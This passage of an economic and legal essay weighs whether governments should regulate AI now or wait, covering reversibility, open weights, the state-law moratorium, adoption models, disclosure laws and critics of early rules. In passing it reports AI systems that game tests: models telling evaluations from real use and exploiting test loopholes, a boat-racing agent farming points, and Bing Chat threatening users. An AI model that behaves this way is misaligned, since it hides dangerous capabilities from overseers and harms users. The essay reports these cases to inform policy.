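In the base example, none of the rule's cost of 10 can be recovered once the government adopts the rule. Suppose instead that the government can repeal the rule if the technology proves harmless, and that doing so recovers a share r of the cost. Acting now then costs 10 at first, with an 80% chance of recovering 10r, so its expected cost is 10 − 8r. Waiting costs 6, so the two choices tie at r = 0.5. At r = 1, the expected cost of acting now is only 2, the same as if the government knew today whether the technology was harmful.

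In Pindyck's $2 billion example, acting at once is the better choice only if the government can recover at least about 75% of the cost. If it can recover less than 62.5%, it would keep the policy even after learning that the damage was only $10 a ton, because keeping it would be worth more than the money recovered by repealing it.

Pindyck notes that the part of a policy's cost that consists of ongoing payments is recoverable, because repeal would stop them. A duty to commission an annual audit therefore has a high r, the recoverable share of the cost, since a company saves the later fees if the duty ends after one year, whereas a duty to redesign a product has a low r. Companies that expect repeal will also put off some spending, which raises r but presumably weakens the protection.

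All of this assumes that learning continues under the rule. That is reasonable for a duty to report accidents, which adds to what the government knows. It is less so for a ban, because nobody can observe how a system behaves in use if its use is forbidden. Sometimes acting also produces information. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, argue that even people who doubt that emissions cause warming have a reason to reduce them, because the reduction would help to show what the cause is. Raising emissions would also produce information, but the increase would be harder to undo.

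Legislators also have to repeal the rule when the answer comes. If s is the chance that the truth emerges while the rule is in force, and t is the chance that legislators then repeal it, the expected loss from acting now is 10 − 8rst. Acting now is better than a wait that is certain to bring an answer only if rst is above 0.5. If r, s and t are each 80%, rst is 0.512, just above the threshold. Legislators may find repeal harder than they expected, because companies that have already paid to comply may come to value a rule that keeps out newcomers.

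Early action compares better with waiting if waiting may not bring an answer either. Suppose half the cost is recoverable, repeal is certain, and the chance of an answer is 90% with or without the rule. Acting now then costs 6.4, compared with 6.8 for waiting.

### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a safeguard overnight or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and users can train away the model's refusals. The company can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone use it.

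This resembles the case of the wild valley. A developer that holds back the weights this spring can still publish them in the summer, but once it publishes them it can't take them back. A rule that requires tests before publication is also easy to reverse. If the government drops it, developers can publish the next day, having lost some months and the money spent on tests.

Even so, a release can be irreversible without being very harmful. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of enabling harm of 100, and a delay for testing causes a loss of 2 on the same scale. Suppose also that the tests catch four out of five dangerous models, which the developer then withholds. Publishing at once has an expected loss of 5. Testing first has an expected loss of 3, with 2 from the delay and 1 from dangerous models that the tests miss. But if people could already do 70% of the same harm with other public models,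 the new release adds at most 30, or 1.5 on average, which is less than the loss from the delay. The case for testing is therefore strongest for a model that can do something no public model can. It is weaker if a developer in another country, beyond the rule's reach, is about to publish an equivalent.

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. It judged that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Waiting for evidence while preparing to act leaves the government free to restrict later models but unable to do anything about a dangerous one published in the meantime.

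### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents and nuclear regulation have both caused large, irreversible losses. The 1986 Chernobyl accident left an exclusion zone that is still in place. Rules that made reactors more expensive also did lasting harm, because utilities that gave up on a reactor often burned coal instead, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows what happens when regulators add a rule after an investment is under way. Construction began in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required emergency plans for the area around each nuclear plant. Suffolk County concluded in 1983 that safe evacuation of its part of Long Island was impossible, and it refused to take part in a plan. The utility finished the plant at a cost of roughly $6 billion, but in 1989 it agreed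 to close the plant, which had never operated commercially.

If the same requirement had existed before construction, the utility could have chosen another site. Pindyck's models and the base example both assume that a rule costs the same whenever the government adopts it. Shoreham is a reason to doubt this for rules that affect physical structures or core designs. In the base example, waiting keeps its advantage until a late rule costs three times as much as an early one. That difference is plausible for a reactor, where a late requirement may mean abandoning the site. It seems much less likely for a duty to publish a safety framework, which a company can write at any stage.

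### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. The bill exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws that make AI easier to deploy. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Senators Ted Cruz of Texas, who championed the ban, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision.

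The moratorium, which supporters presented as a pause, would have been harder to reverse than a legislature's own decision to wait. A legislature that is waiting can act as soon as it changes its mind. Under the moratorium, a state that found clear evidence of harm in the second year could have done little about it until the eleventh, unless Congress passed a law ending the ban early. Such a law would have been harder to pass than the ban itself, because it would ordinarily have needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, while the ban was in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority.

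Its defenders reasonably worried about conflicting laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 bills on AI in 2025, and a small company selling software nationwide could face many definitions of the same term. A large state like California can also set the rules for everyone, because few developers will give up its customers, and voters in the other 49 states have no say in those rules. They also pointed to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from taxing internet access while the industry was young.

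Critics replied that most of those bills would never become law, and that companies already cope with state differences in privacy and insurance law. They also objected that the moratorium blocked state rules without setting a federal standard to replace them. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, urged Congress to reject it. The internet precedent also supports the critics, because Congress enacted that tax ban as a temporary three-year measure, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

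Suppose, in the base example, that conflicting state rules cost 15, a single federal rule costs 10, and a moratorium leaves Congress as the only body able to act once the truth is known. If m is the chance that Congress then acts on bad news, the moratorium has an expected cost of 20 − 14m. If the states would otherwise legislate at once, at a cost of 15, the moratorium is better as long as m is above about 36%. If they would wait for the evidence and act only if the technology proved harmful, their approach would cost 7, and m would have to be above about 93%. So the case for the moratorium depends on two forecasts, that states will act rashly and that Congress will act when it needs to. There is better evidence for the first. Colorado legislated early, though it later postponed its law, and Congress has yet to pass a comprehensive AI statute.

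Since the Senate vote, supporters of pre-emption (a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject) have tried other routes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a later president can withdraw it without Congress, so it is much easier to reverse than the moratorium would have been. It may still discourage states from passing AI laws, because defending them in court costs money.

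The House draft of June 2026 again proposed overriding state AI rules through legislation, this time for three years instead of ten. The shorter period would limit how much harm can build up before states regain their powers, if Congress lets the override lapse. The draft had not become law by December 2026, and states could still write and enforce their own AI rules.

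## How regulators learn, and what waiting fails to teach

A three-year override of state AI laws would give Congress three years to learn more. How much it learned would depend on the source of the information. Some information comes with time, whatever the government does, as when a court decides a case or another country tries a rule. Some comes only when people use the technology. Schools, for example, learned how chatbots affect homework after students already had them. The rest comes from deliberate investigation, such as tests, audits and inspections.

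Regulators who wait learn from a technology's use only if someone records what happens, and they learn from investigation only if someone has the money and access to carry it out. Tewari similarly argues that a company that waits to adopt AI keeps its options open but doesn't learn how the technology would work in its own offices, which it could learn from a small pilot.

The right source of evidence depends on the risk. Evidence of bias in hiring software comes mostly from use, but employers and software companies hold the records and have little reason to publish them. It would be too dangerous to learn from use whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, so that evidence has to come from investigation. Waiting three more years would not settle either question unless someone collected the evidence.

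### When time alone reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) presents an economic model of how quickly society should adopt a powerful new technology that might prove dangerous. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will happen.

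A sector should switch once

extra output today > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology will cause a disaster, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it strikes, and even odds of getting stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance of one falls to about 8%, and the new technology produces about 13% more than the old. That gain exceeds the least vulnerable sector's expected loss from switching, which is about 11% of the old technology's output, so that sector should switch. A sector facing damage of three times its output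 should wait, because its expected loss is about 44%.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years in this example, or almost 60 if the new technology improves by 3.8% a year. With these numbers, their condition implies that faster improvement should lead the first sectors to switch sooner (after about 9 years instead of 18) but the last ones to switch later. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt more.

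These results all depend on how the model assumes society learns. The probability of disaster falls over time at a rate unaffected by how many sectors use the technology. With 2.6% growth, nobody uses it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster still falls from 20% to about 9%. The economists defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave the opposite possibility, that early adoption helps society learn, for later work.

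### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024) examined that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, later published in *Economic Policy* (2025). In his model, a planner chooses how much AI society uses in each of two periods. Full use for one period brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, full use also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of finding out by the second period equals the share of society that used it in the first, so the planner learns nothing if no one uses it.

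If society can stop using AI after bad news, it should adopt fully at once as long as

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs imply a plus.) Without any learning, the planner would adopt only if μ were below b/d, which is a lower figure. So learning through use justifies trying a technology that the planner expects to do more harm than good in the first period.

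Take b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. The share of society that should use AI in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a planner sees a 35% chance that AI will prove unsafe, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But there is a 65% chance that AI proves safe, which would bring society a second-period benefit worth 0.9 today. The average gain is 0.585, which is more than the loss. If adoption cannot be undone, the same planner should not adopt AI at all, and a more optimistic planner, who puts the risk at 20%, should hold back part of society so that not everyone is stuck with AI if the news is bad.

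Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", meaning that researchers can discover harm without anyone using the technology. Waiting may then be better than trying the technology, even when adoption is reversible, because it spares society the first-period loss. In the 35% case, waiting is better once the laboratory has more than about a 58% chance of detecting the harm.

Laboratory tests detect some harms better than others. Gans argues that results from controlled tests carry over fairly well to real use for drugs and building codes, but he expects them to carry over less well where people change their behaviour in response. A test might show that a chatbot makes students' essays hard to grade, but it would miss how schools and students adapt over several years. Tests of the models themselves have also become less reliable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,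 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This lowers the laboratory's chance of success in Gans's model. It strengthens the case for learning from use, but only for products that society can withdraw afterwards, which excludes models whose weights have been published.

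### Why the two models disagree

The disagreement comes from one equation, which describes how the planner learns. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner learns at the same speed however many people use AI, so slow adoption doesn't delay learning, and it limits the number of sectors that get stuck. Gans's planner learns only as people use AI, so slow adoption also slows learning. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody adopts AI for 18 years. A planner who learned as Gans assumes would learn nothing in that time and would still put the chance of disaster at 20%.

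The models also differ on reversal: Acemoglu and Lensman give every sector some chance of being unable to reverse adoption, while Gans works out the fully reversible and fully irreversible cases separately. Both recommend caution when adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a short account of the debate for general readers, argues that the strength of the case for a pause depends on what is learned during it.

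Neither model supports delaying legislation. Both concern how fast society adopts AI, not when to pass a statute, and postponing a law lets companies set that pace rather than slowing it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt AI too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman's remedies are taxes on use or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors, and both require a law at the start.

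Gans does not supply an argument against early legislation either. His planner can try AI at 35% because it will notice the harm and then stop. A real government needs reports from users or companies to notice the harm, and legal powers to stop the use. If it has neither, it will not learn from the harm that widespread use causes.

### Tests, speed limits and time for research

In several newer models, policy can organise learning. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release a system to everyone or first beta test it on a limited group. Small tests are informative for their size. In one version of the formula, a test with 1% of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 10% chance of giving one, and a test with 25% has a 50% chance. So if the risk is too uncertain for full release and the developer can later withdraw the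 system, testing it on some users is always worthwhile.

Developers in the model also test, but they test on too many people and release too readily, since most of the harm falls on others. Taxing the harm, the usual remedy in economics, fails here because developers are more optimistic than the regulator, so they expect to pay little for damages and release anyway. A tax set in advance would have to correct for each developer's optimism, and developers would pretend to be pessimists to lower it. The best policy in the model is for the regulator to cap the size of the test and then approve the system or order its withdrawal. The regulator therefore gets the knowledge it needs for the second decision from a test run under a rule already in force.

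Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as such a test. The case for testing weakens if the test cannot be undone. In their irreversible version, the regulator allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbids the rest. That version is rather stark because it gives the second period no weight. A test on a few hundred people might still inform the decision about millions, even if the testers' exposure were permanent.

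*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that learns both by scaling up its technology and by letting time pass. The company cares less about harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. Scaling up is irreversible. The paper shows that the regulator should cap how far the technology can scale in each period, and raise the cap as the regulator's own information allows. This gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the company might be learning.

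The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. A company that stays below the cap has either learned something bad or wants to keep its options open. Because the company tolerates more risk than society does, society would want the same caution, so the regulator doesn't need to find out what the company knows. The cap is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator will not want to abandon later. But the economists leave open where the limits should be, who should decide them and how anyone would enforce them. They also judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments was premature, because later models did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them.

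Waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, though the value of that time depends on whether their research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling without delaying any advance by more than 12 months. In the paper's example, the final model's risk without new safety work would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. With all of a company's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 of the 30 available months.

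If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. If it is productive enough, a company could work only on safety at first and then proceed with normal development. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and gives up 13% of the value of AI services over five years. These figures rest on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way. The regulator has to write the rule before it knows how productive the research is, and an idle pause would not reveal this.

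### Whether evidence must come before rules

If most of the useful knowledge comes from investigation and records, then insisting on evidence before passing any rule can be self-defeating. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes this argument in detail. It responds to people such as Governor Newsom, who called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, and to a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other scholars wrote that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence.

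They first argue that the existing evidence is a skewed sample of the risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. It is relatively easy to train a model not to insult a group of people, and much harder to remove the subtler associations that affect how it describes them. And there is no record of a new kind of disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

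This argument is persuasive about missing evidence, but it does not show whether the available evidence overstates or understates the risks. Researchers and journalists also have reasons to publicise alarming results, and a model that behaves badly in an artificial test attracts more attention than one that behaves normally. A bias in either direction is a reason to collect more representative evidence.

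Casper and colleagues add that industries facing regulation have often demanded more evidence to delay it. They cite tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and note that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had business ties that it did not disclose. These cases show that calls for evidence can be insincere. However, the danger was real in all four, and a list of false alarms might suggest the opposite lesson. Someone with a stake in the outcome can still be right that the evidence is thin.

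The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by requiring them to document or report something. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. It can't be a good reason to postpone a process rule, because process rules reduce that ignorance.

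They also doubt that companies will volunteer the information. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers they notice, since an opponent could use the documents in court. A company that looks for problems may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't, unless the law requires every company to look.

They conclude from this that governments should adopt process rules now, and list 15 measures, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

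In the base example, a process rule can change whether the government should adopt a substantive one now. Suppose the government has only a 30% chance of getting an answer by waiting. The expected loss from waiting is then 11.6 points, so it should adopt the 10-point rule at once. Now suppose a reporting law adds a loss of 1 point but raises the chance of an answer to 80%. The expected loss from waiting falls to 7.6 points, or 8.6 including the reporting law. This is less than 10, so the government should pass the reporting law today and hold off on the stronger rule. People who want to wait on strong rules therefore have a particular reason to support reporting laws.

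Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the 15 measures would burden developers, and they reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of what the measures require. The second is that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of evidence. The first reply is weaker because the measures differ widely in how much they burden developers. Registering a model takes an afternoon's paperwork, while an independent risk assessment can be expensive and delay a release. California's legislators evidently saw this difference when they kept disclosure in SB 53 and removed compulsory audits.

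The other side has since moved closer. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, an article in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should help generate evidence as well as draw on it, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to look for ways to generate it faster. According to a summary by Harvard D3, they want governments to encourage testing before release and to make major AI companies disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a Stanford HAI interview about the article, the scholars acknowledge that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation. Eight of the article's 20 authors also worked on Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for Newsom after his veto.

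Both camps, then, support disclosure, but they still seem to differ over substantive rules for dangers without a precedent. A high standard of evidence for such dangers may be impossible to meet before the harm occurs, while a low one would admit many fears that never come true. Stanford HAI notes that fields already accept different kinds of evidence. Health policy may rely on trial results, whereas economic policy may rely on forecasts. Regulating AI based on forecasts would be roughly what central banks already do, though they have a long record against which to check theirs.

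Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" close to the Collingridge dilemma: AI develops quickly, evidence about its risks appears slowly, and a government can go wrong by acting too early or by waiting for conclusive data. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say how to choose. Governments can often speed up the evidence, though the phrase suggests that it emerges at a fixed speed, as it does in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers from many countries agree, says that policymakers could greatly help research by setting up ways for frontier developers to report.

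### What disclosure laws add

Governments have begun to put this into practice. Four measures show the range:

| Measure | What developers must disclose | Deadline for reporting incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new frontier model, and confidential summaries of risks from models in internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 |
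| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework and related reports, much as in California | 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, with duties from January 2027 |
| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework and a report on each of the most powerful models, both to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with duties under the AI Act |
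| US Commerce Department rule | Quarterly reports on the training of large models, their security and test results, and on large computing clusters | None | Proposed in September 2024 and never adopted |

SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its most novel requirement is probably the summaries about internal use, which normally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months. A company may use its most capable model internally for months before any customer sees it, and without the summaries, outsiders would have no way of knowing what risks the company had found.

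The European code requires more detail. Before putting a model on the market, a company that signs the code's safety chapter has to explain to the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable, and on what evidence. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that would help reduce the risks. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

The Commerce Department's rule would have required companies to report training runs planned for the next six months, so the government would have learned about models before they existed. The state laws deal mostly with models that developers have already built. The department relied on an executive order by President Biden, which left the rule vulnerable to a change of president. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the rule had produced any reports. Casper and colleagues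 wrote a few weeks later that the rule might be permanently stalled, and no later rule replaced it.

So far these laws have revealed more about companies' plans than about what goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most without a legal duty to do so. It is therefore hard to say what SB 53 added, beyond making it harder for a company to withdraw its framework later. California's incident reports are confidential, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. New York's duties have not started. The European reports go to officials, who may have learned a good deal that the public has not.

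Keeping incident reports confidential makes them less useful for informing legislation, because legislators can't base their votes on reports they haven't seen. Developers have a fair case for confidentiality, since a detailed account of how someone got round a model's safeguards could help the next attacker. But an annual summary with the names removed might show that incidents had doubled without showing whether the models had become more dangerous, more people had used them, or companies had become better at reporting. To distinguish between these explanations, a regulator needs figures on use as well as on accidents.

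The laws also focus on particular dangers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its reports will therefore provide little evidence about whether hiring software discriminates, which is the question Colorado's legislators had to answer. A state that postponed a law on algorithmic bias and relied on SB 53 for evidence would still lack that evidence when the postponement ended.

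### Waiting for better judgement

Some questions about AI depend more on judgement than on missing facts. Whether an AI system could have interests that the law should protect is partly a moral question, and more incident reports would not answer it. They also would not show how countries should divide the resources of space if AI made them reachable. People may handle such questions better after more debate, and perhaps with help from AI systems that reason better than today's.

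In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that this would raise many problems besides controlling AI itself. One response is to leave most of those problems to later, more capable AI. They accept waiting on some problems, because good AI advice could soon solve them with less effort. But they argue that waiting fails for decisions that must be made before that advice is available.

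Faster progress makes that more likely. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its start to the bombing of Hiroshima. If a century's events took ten years, the project would have taken less than four months, and governments would have had correspondingly less time to agree on what to do with the bomb. AI advice might speed up the analysis, but legislatures would still need to debate and vote, and voters would still need time to make up their minds.

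In the base example, good advice quickly loses its value when it is delayed. Suppose that the technology, if harmful, does another 20 of harm in each period until a perfectly reliable adviser arrives. Waiting one period is still better than acting now, but waiting two is no better than acting now. Waiting three is worse, with a loss of 14 instead of 10, so a government that expects the adviser after three periods should act now.

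If models can recognise a test, officials will also struggle to establish whether an AI adviser is reliable before they depend on it, and the company that built the adviser may have an interest in the answer. This matters less for drafting a clause, where a lawyer can read the result, than for deciding whether an AI system deserves rights, where there is no agreed answer to compare the advice with.

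This kind of waiting therefore works best for questions on which little becomes fixed in the meantime. Claims to distant resources in space qualify as long as nobody can reach them. The legal status of AI systems may qualify for a shorter time. Companies are already building businesses on the assumption that they own these systems outright, and the more they invest, the harder it will be for a later legislature to decide otherwise.

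## Rules written too early

A law can become as hard to change as the businesses that grow up without one. This hardly mattered in the base example, because the rule prevented all the harm still to come. Suppose instead that an early rule, written with less knowledge, prevents only 80% of the harm, and that nobody can amend it. There is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case 20 of the 100 units of harm still occur. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 instead of 10, while waiting for a conclusive answer and then adopting a sound rule still costs 6.

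The advantage of waiting doubles from 4 to 8. Even if the government learns nothing while it waits, its loss is 14, no more than if it acts now. So a government that expects its first attempt to be this flawed is no worse off waiting, and it benefits if it uses the time to learn how to write a better rule.

### How a rule misses its purpose

Misspecification is a mismatch between what a rule targets and the risk it was meant to reduce. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, borrows the term from AI research. In a 2016 example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure than winning. The agent scored highly by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses over and over, but never finished the race.

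Legislators also rely on substitutes of this kind. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but it is far easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. An imperfect fit is a reason to reject a rule only if the rule misses most of the risk or restricts a great deal that is harmless.

A rule can have the wrong target. If a town bans vehicles from a park to stop loud music, people will carry their speakers in. A rule can also have the right target but use a poor measure of it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed missiles that flew part of an orbit and came down before completing it. Circumstances can also change after a sensible rule is written. When Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, its drafters had in mind the "black boxes" people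 used to decode cable television. Pirates turned to free software instead, and courts applied the law to computer code and even to web links, which brought the law into conflict with free speech.

Waiting helps with some of these failures more than others. After a season of complaints, the town would know that speakers were the problem. Waiting helps with a bad measure only if somebody develops a better one, which may never happen. And a legislature that waits for one technical change to pass may then face another.

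Lawmakers can draft a law badly even when the technology is familiar. The main wording of the American law against computer hacking dates from 1996, when computers were no longer new. Read literally, the law made it a crime to break a website's terms of service or check social media at work, and prosecutors brought several cases on that basis before the courts interpreted it more narrowly.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

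Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. He set out his case against early rules in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that produces a podcast, in September 2025. He does not think that AI will matter little, since he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody yet understands the shape of advanced AI well enough to know how to govern it.
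2. Anyone who writes an ambitious law now has to assume an answer anyway.
3. Laws create path dependence, meaning that people and institutions adjust to them, so the assumption becomes hard to drop.
4. An ambitious early law may therefore lock society into a bad course, and even bring about the outcome it was meant to prevent.

His example for the first step is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it by giving a model an enormous working memory, in which case he thinks governance would change little. Or they might let the model update its own weights as it works. People in June would then be using a different model from the one a regulator tested in March.

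Ball worries that a few hugely valuable companies could come to dominate everyone else, and he thinks open-source AI models may be a good protection. A law written to stop AI from escaping human control might restrict those models and so concentrate power further. He adds that he could be wrong and that open models may turn out to be terrible, which he takes as another reason not to decide yet. But postponing the law does not keep the question open if developers publish their models' weights in the meantime.

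Ball also fears that other groups would take over a new regulator. If a state set up an agency to prevent AI catastrophes, teachers' unions and professional bodies would press it to protect their members' jobs. He cites Nevada and Illinois, which have barred chatbots from providing mental health services.

The second step is the easiest to dispute, because some laws assume very little about the future. Ball agrees and makes exceptions for them. He supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, which he thinks would help on almost any path AI might take. He also supports early action against well-defined threats, such as quantum computers that could break today's encryption. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians know what it could do, so governments and companies are already adopting new encryption. He considers biosecurity and cybersecurity threats similar, though less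 well defined. His objection to large early steps therefore still allows many modest measures.

Ball writes in *How I Approach AI Policy* that he suspected in 2024 that models would soon pose new biological and cybersecurity risks, but he was not confident enough about the timing or nature of the threat to support SB 1047, a California frontier AI bill. He also thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its compute threshold. He said publicly that he would reconsider if models learned to reflect, catch their mistakes and backtrack. OpenAI's o1 model showed these abilities within about a month of the bill's final amendments, and a year later he supported SB 53, a later California frontier AI bill.

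Ball had said in advance what finding would persuade him to stop waiting, which few advocates of delay do. But both the evidence and the bill had changed by the time he supported SB 53, so his support doesn't show that o1 alone would have persuaded him to back SB 1047.

He argues that the delay did little harm, because no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk of a rare one. His standard of proof is also questionable. He will bet his own money on his forecasts, but he is wary of recommending policies that affect millions of people even when he is 60 or 70% confident. The confidence needed for a rule should depend on the stakes. In the base example, a one-in-five chance of danger is enough to justify a sound rule if the alternative is never to act.

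In 2026 Ball joined OpenAI, one of the companies these laws cover, to lead a policy team, though he kept the freedom to publish his own views. He still makes the same exceptions. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he welcomed the transparency provisions in the California, New York and Illinois laws. He also expects companies to make the most consequential decisions, such as how to use their models to build better ones, before any public release. Rules triggered by release would miss those decisions, and so would a government that waited for released products to cause trouble.

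### Signs that arrive too late

In *A Moving Target* (2025), Leicht looks for a sign that a government has waited long enough to make rules, and concludes that none is reliable. He wants to know which technical paradigm (the basic way developers make models more capable) will last, because good rules depend on it. For instance, regulators should watch training if capability comes from bigger training runs, but they should watch how companies use a model if capability comes from letting it compute for longer on each answer.

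Leading indicators, which change before the technology does, include where companies put their computing power and what researchers publish. But the best chips are good for almost any kind of AI, and owners can rent out parts of a data centre, so it is hard to tell from a new cluster how it will be used. Leicht thinks nobody could have foreseen the shift to reasoning models like o1 from public information about computing. Published research is also a limited guide, because some ideas take years to become important and others first become public inside a finished product.

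Lagging indicators, such as job losses, economic growth or actual harm, are easier to interpret. They work if AI's effects build up gradually. Leicht worries that models could stay just short of some important ability for months, then reach it after a small improvement, and that the most dangerous period might be over by the time the effects appeared in statistics.

Leicht concludes that governments do not know enough for comprehensive regulation. But if no indicator arrives in time, waiting may not help much either. In the base example, suppose a later rule would have the same 80% flaw as an early one. Waiting then leads to a loss of 9.2 if the government learns whether the technology is dangerous and 17.2 if it does not, so waiting is better than acting now only if the chance of learning this is above 40%. If the later rule would be sound, waiting is better given any chance of learning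 this. Leicht gives reasons to doubt both that the government will learn this in time and that the later rule would be sound, so his argument counts against detailed, comprehensive laws at any date more than it supports waiting to pass one later.

Leicht himself opposed the moratorium on state AI laws because governments might suddenly need to act. He also supports transparency rules now, partly because they help show which paradigm is winning.

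### The Audio Home Recording Act

In 1992 many people in the music business expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes. That year the U.S. Congress passed the *Audio Home Recording Act*, which required manufacturers of digital recorders to pay royalties and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, the Act protected people who taped music at home, which settled a long dispute.

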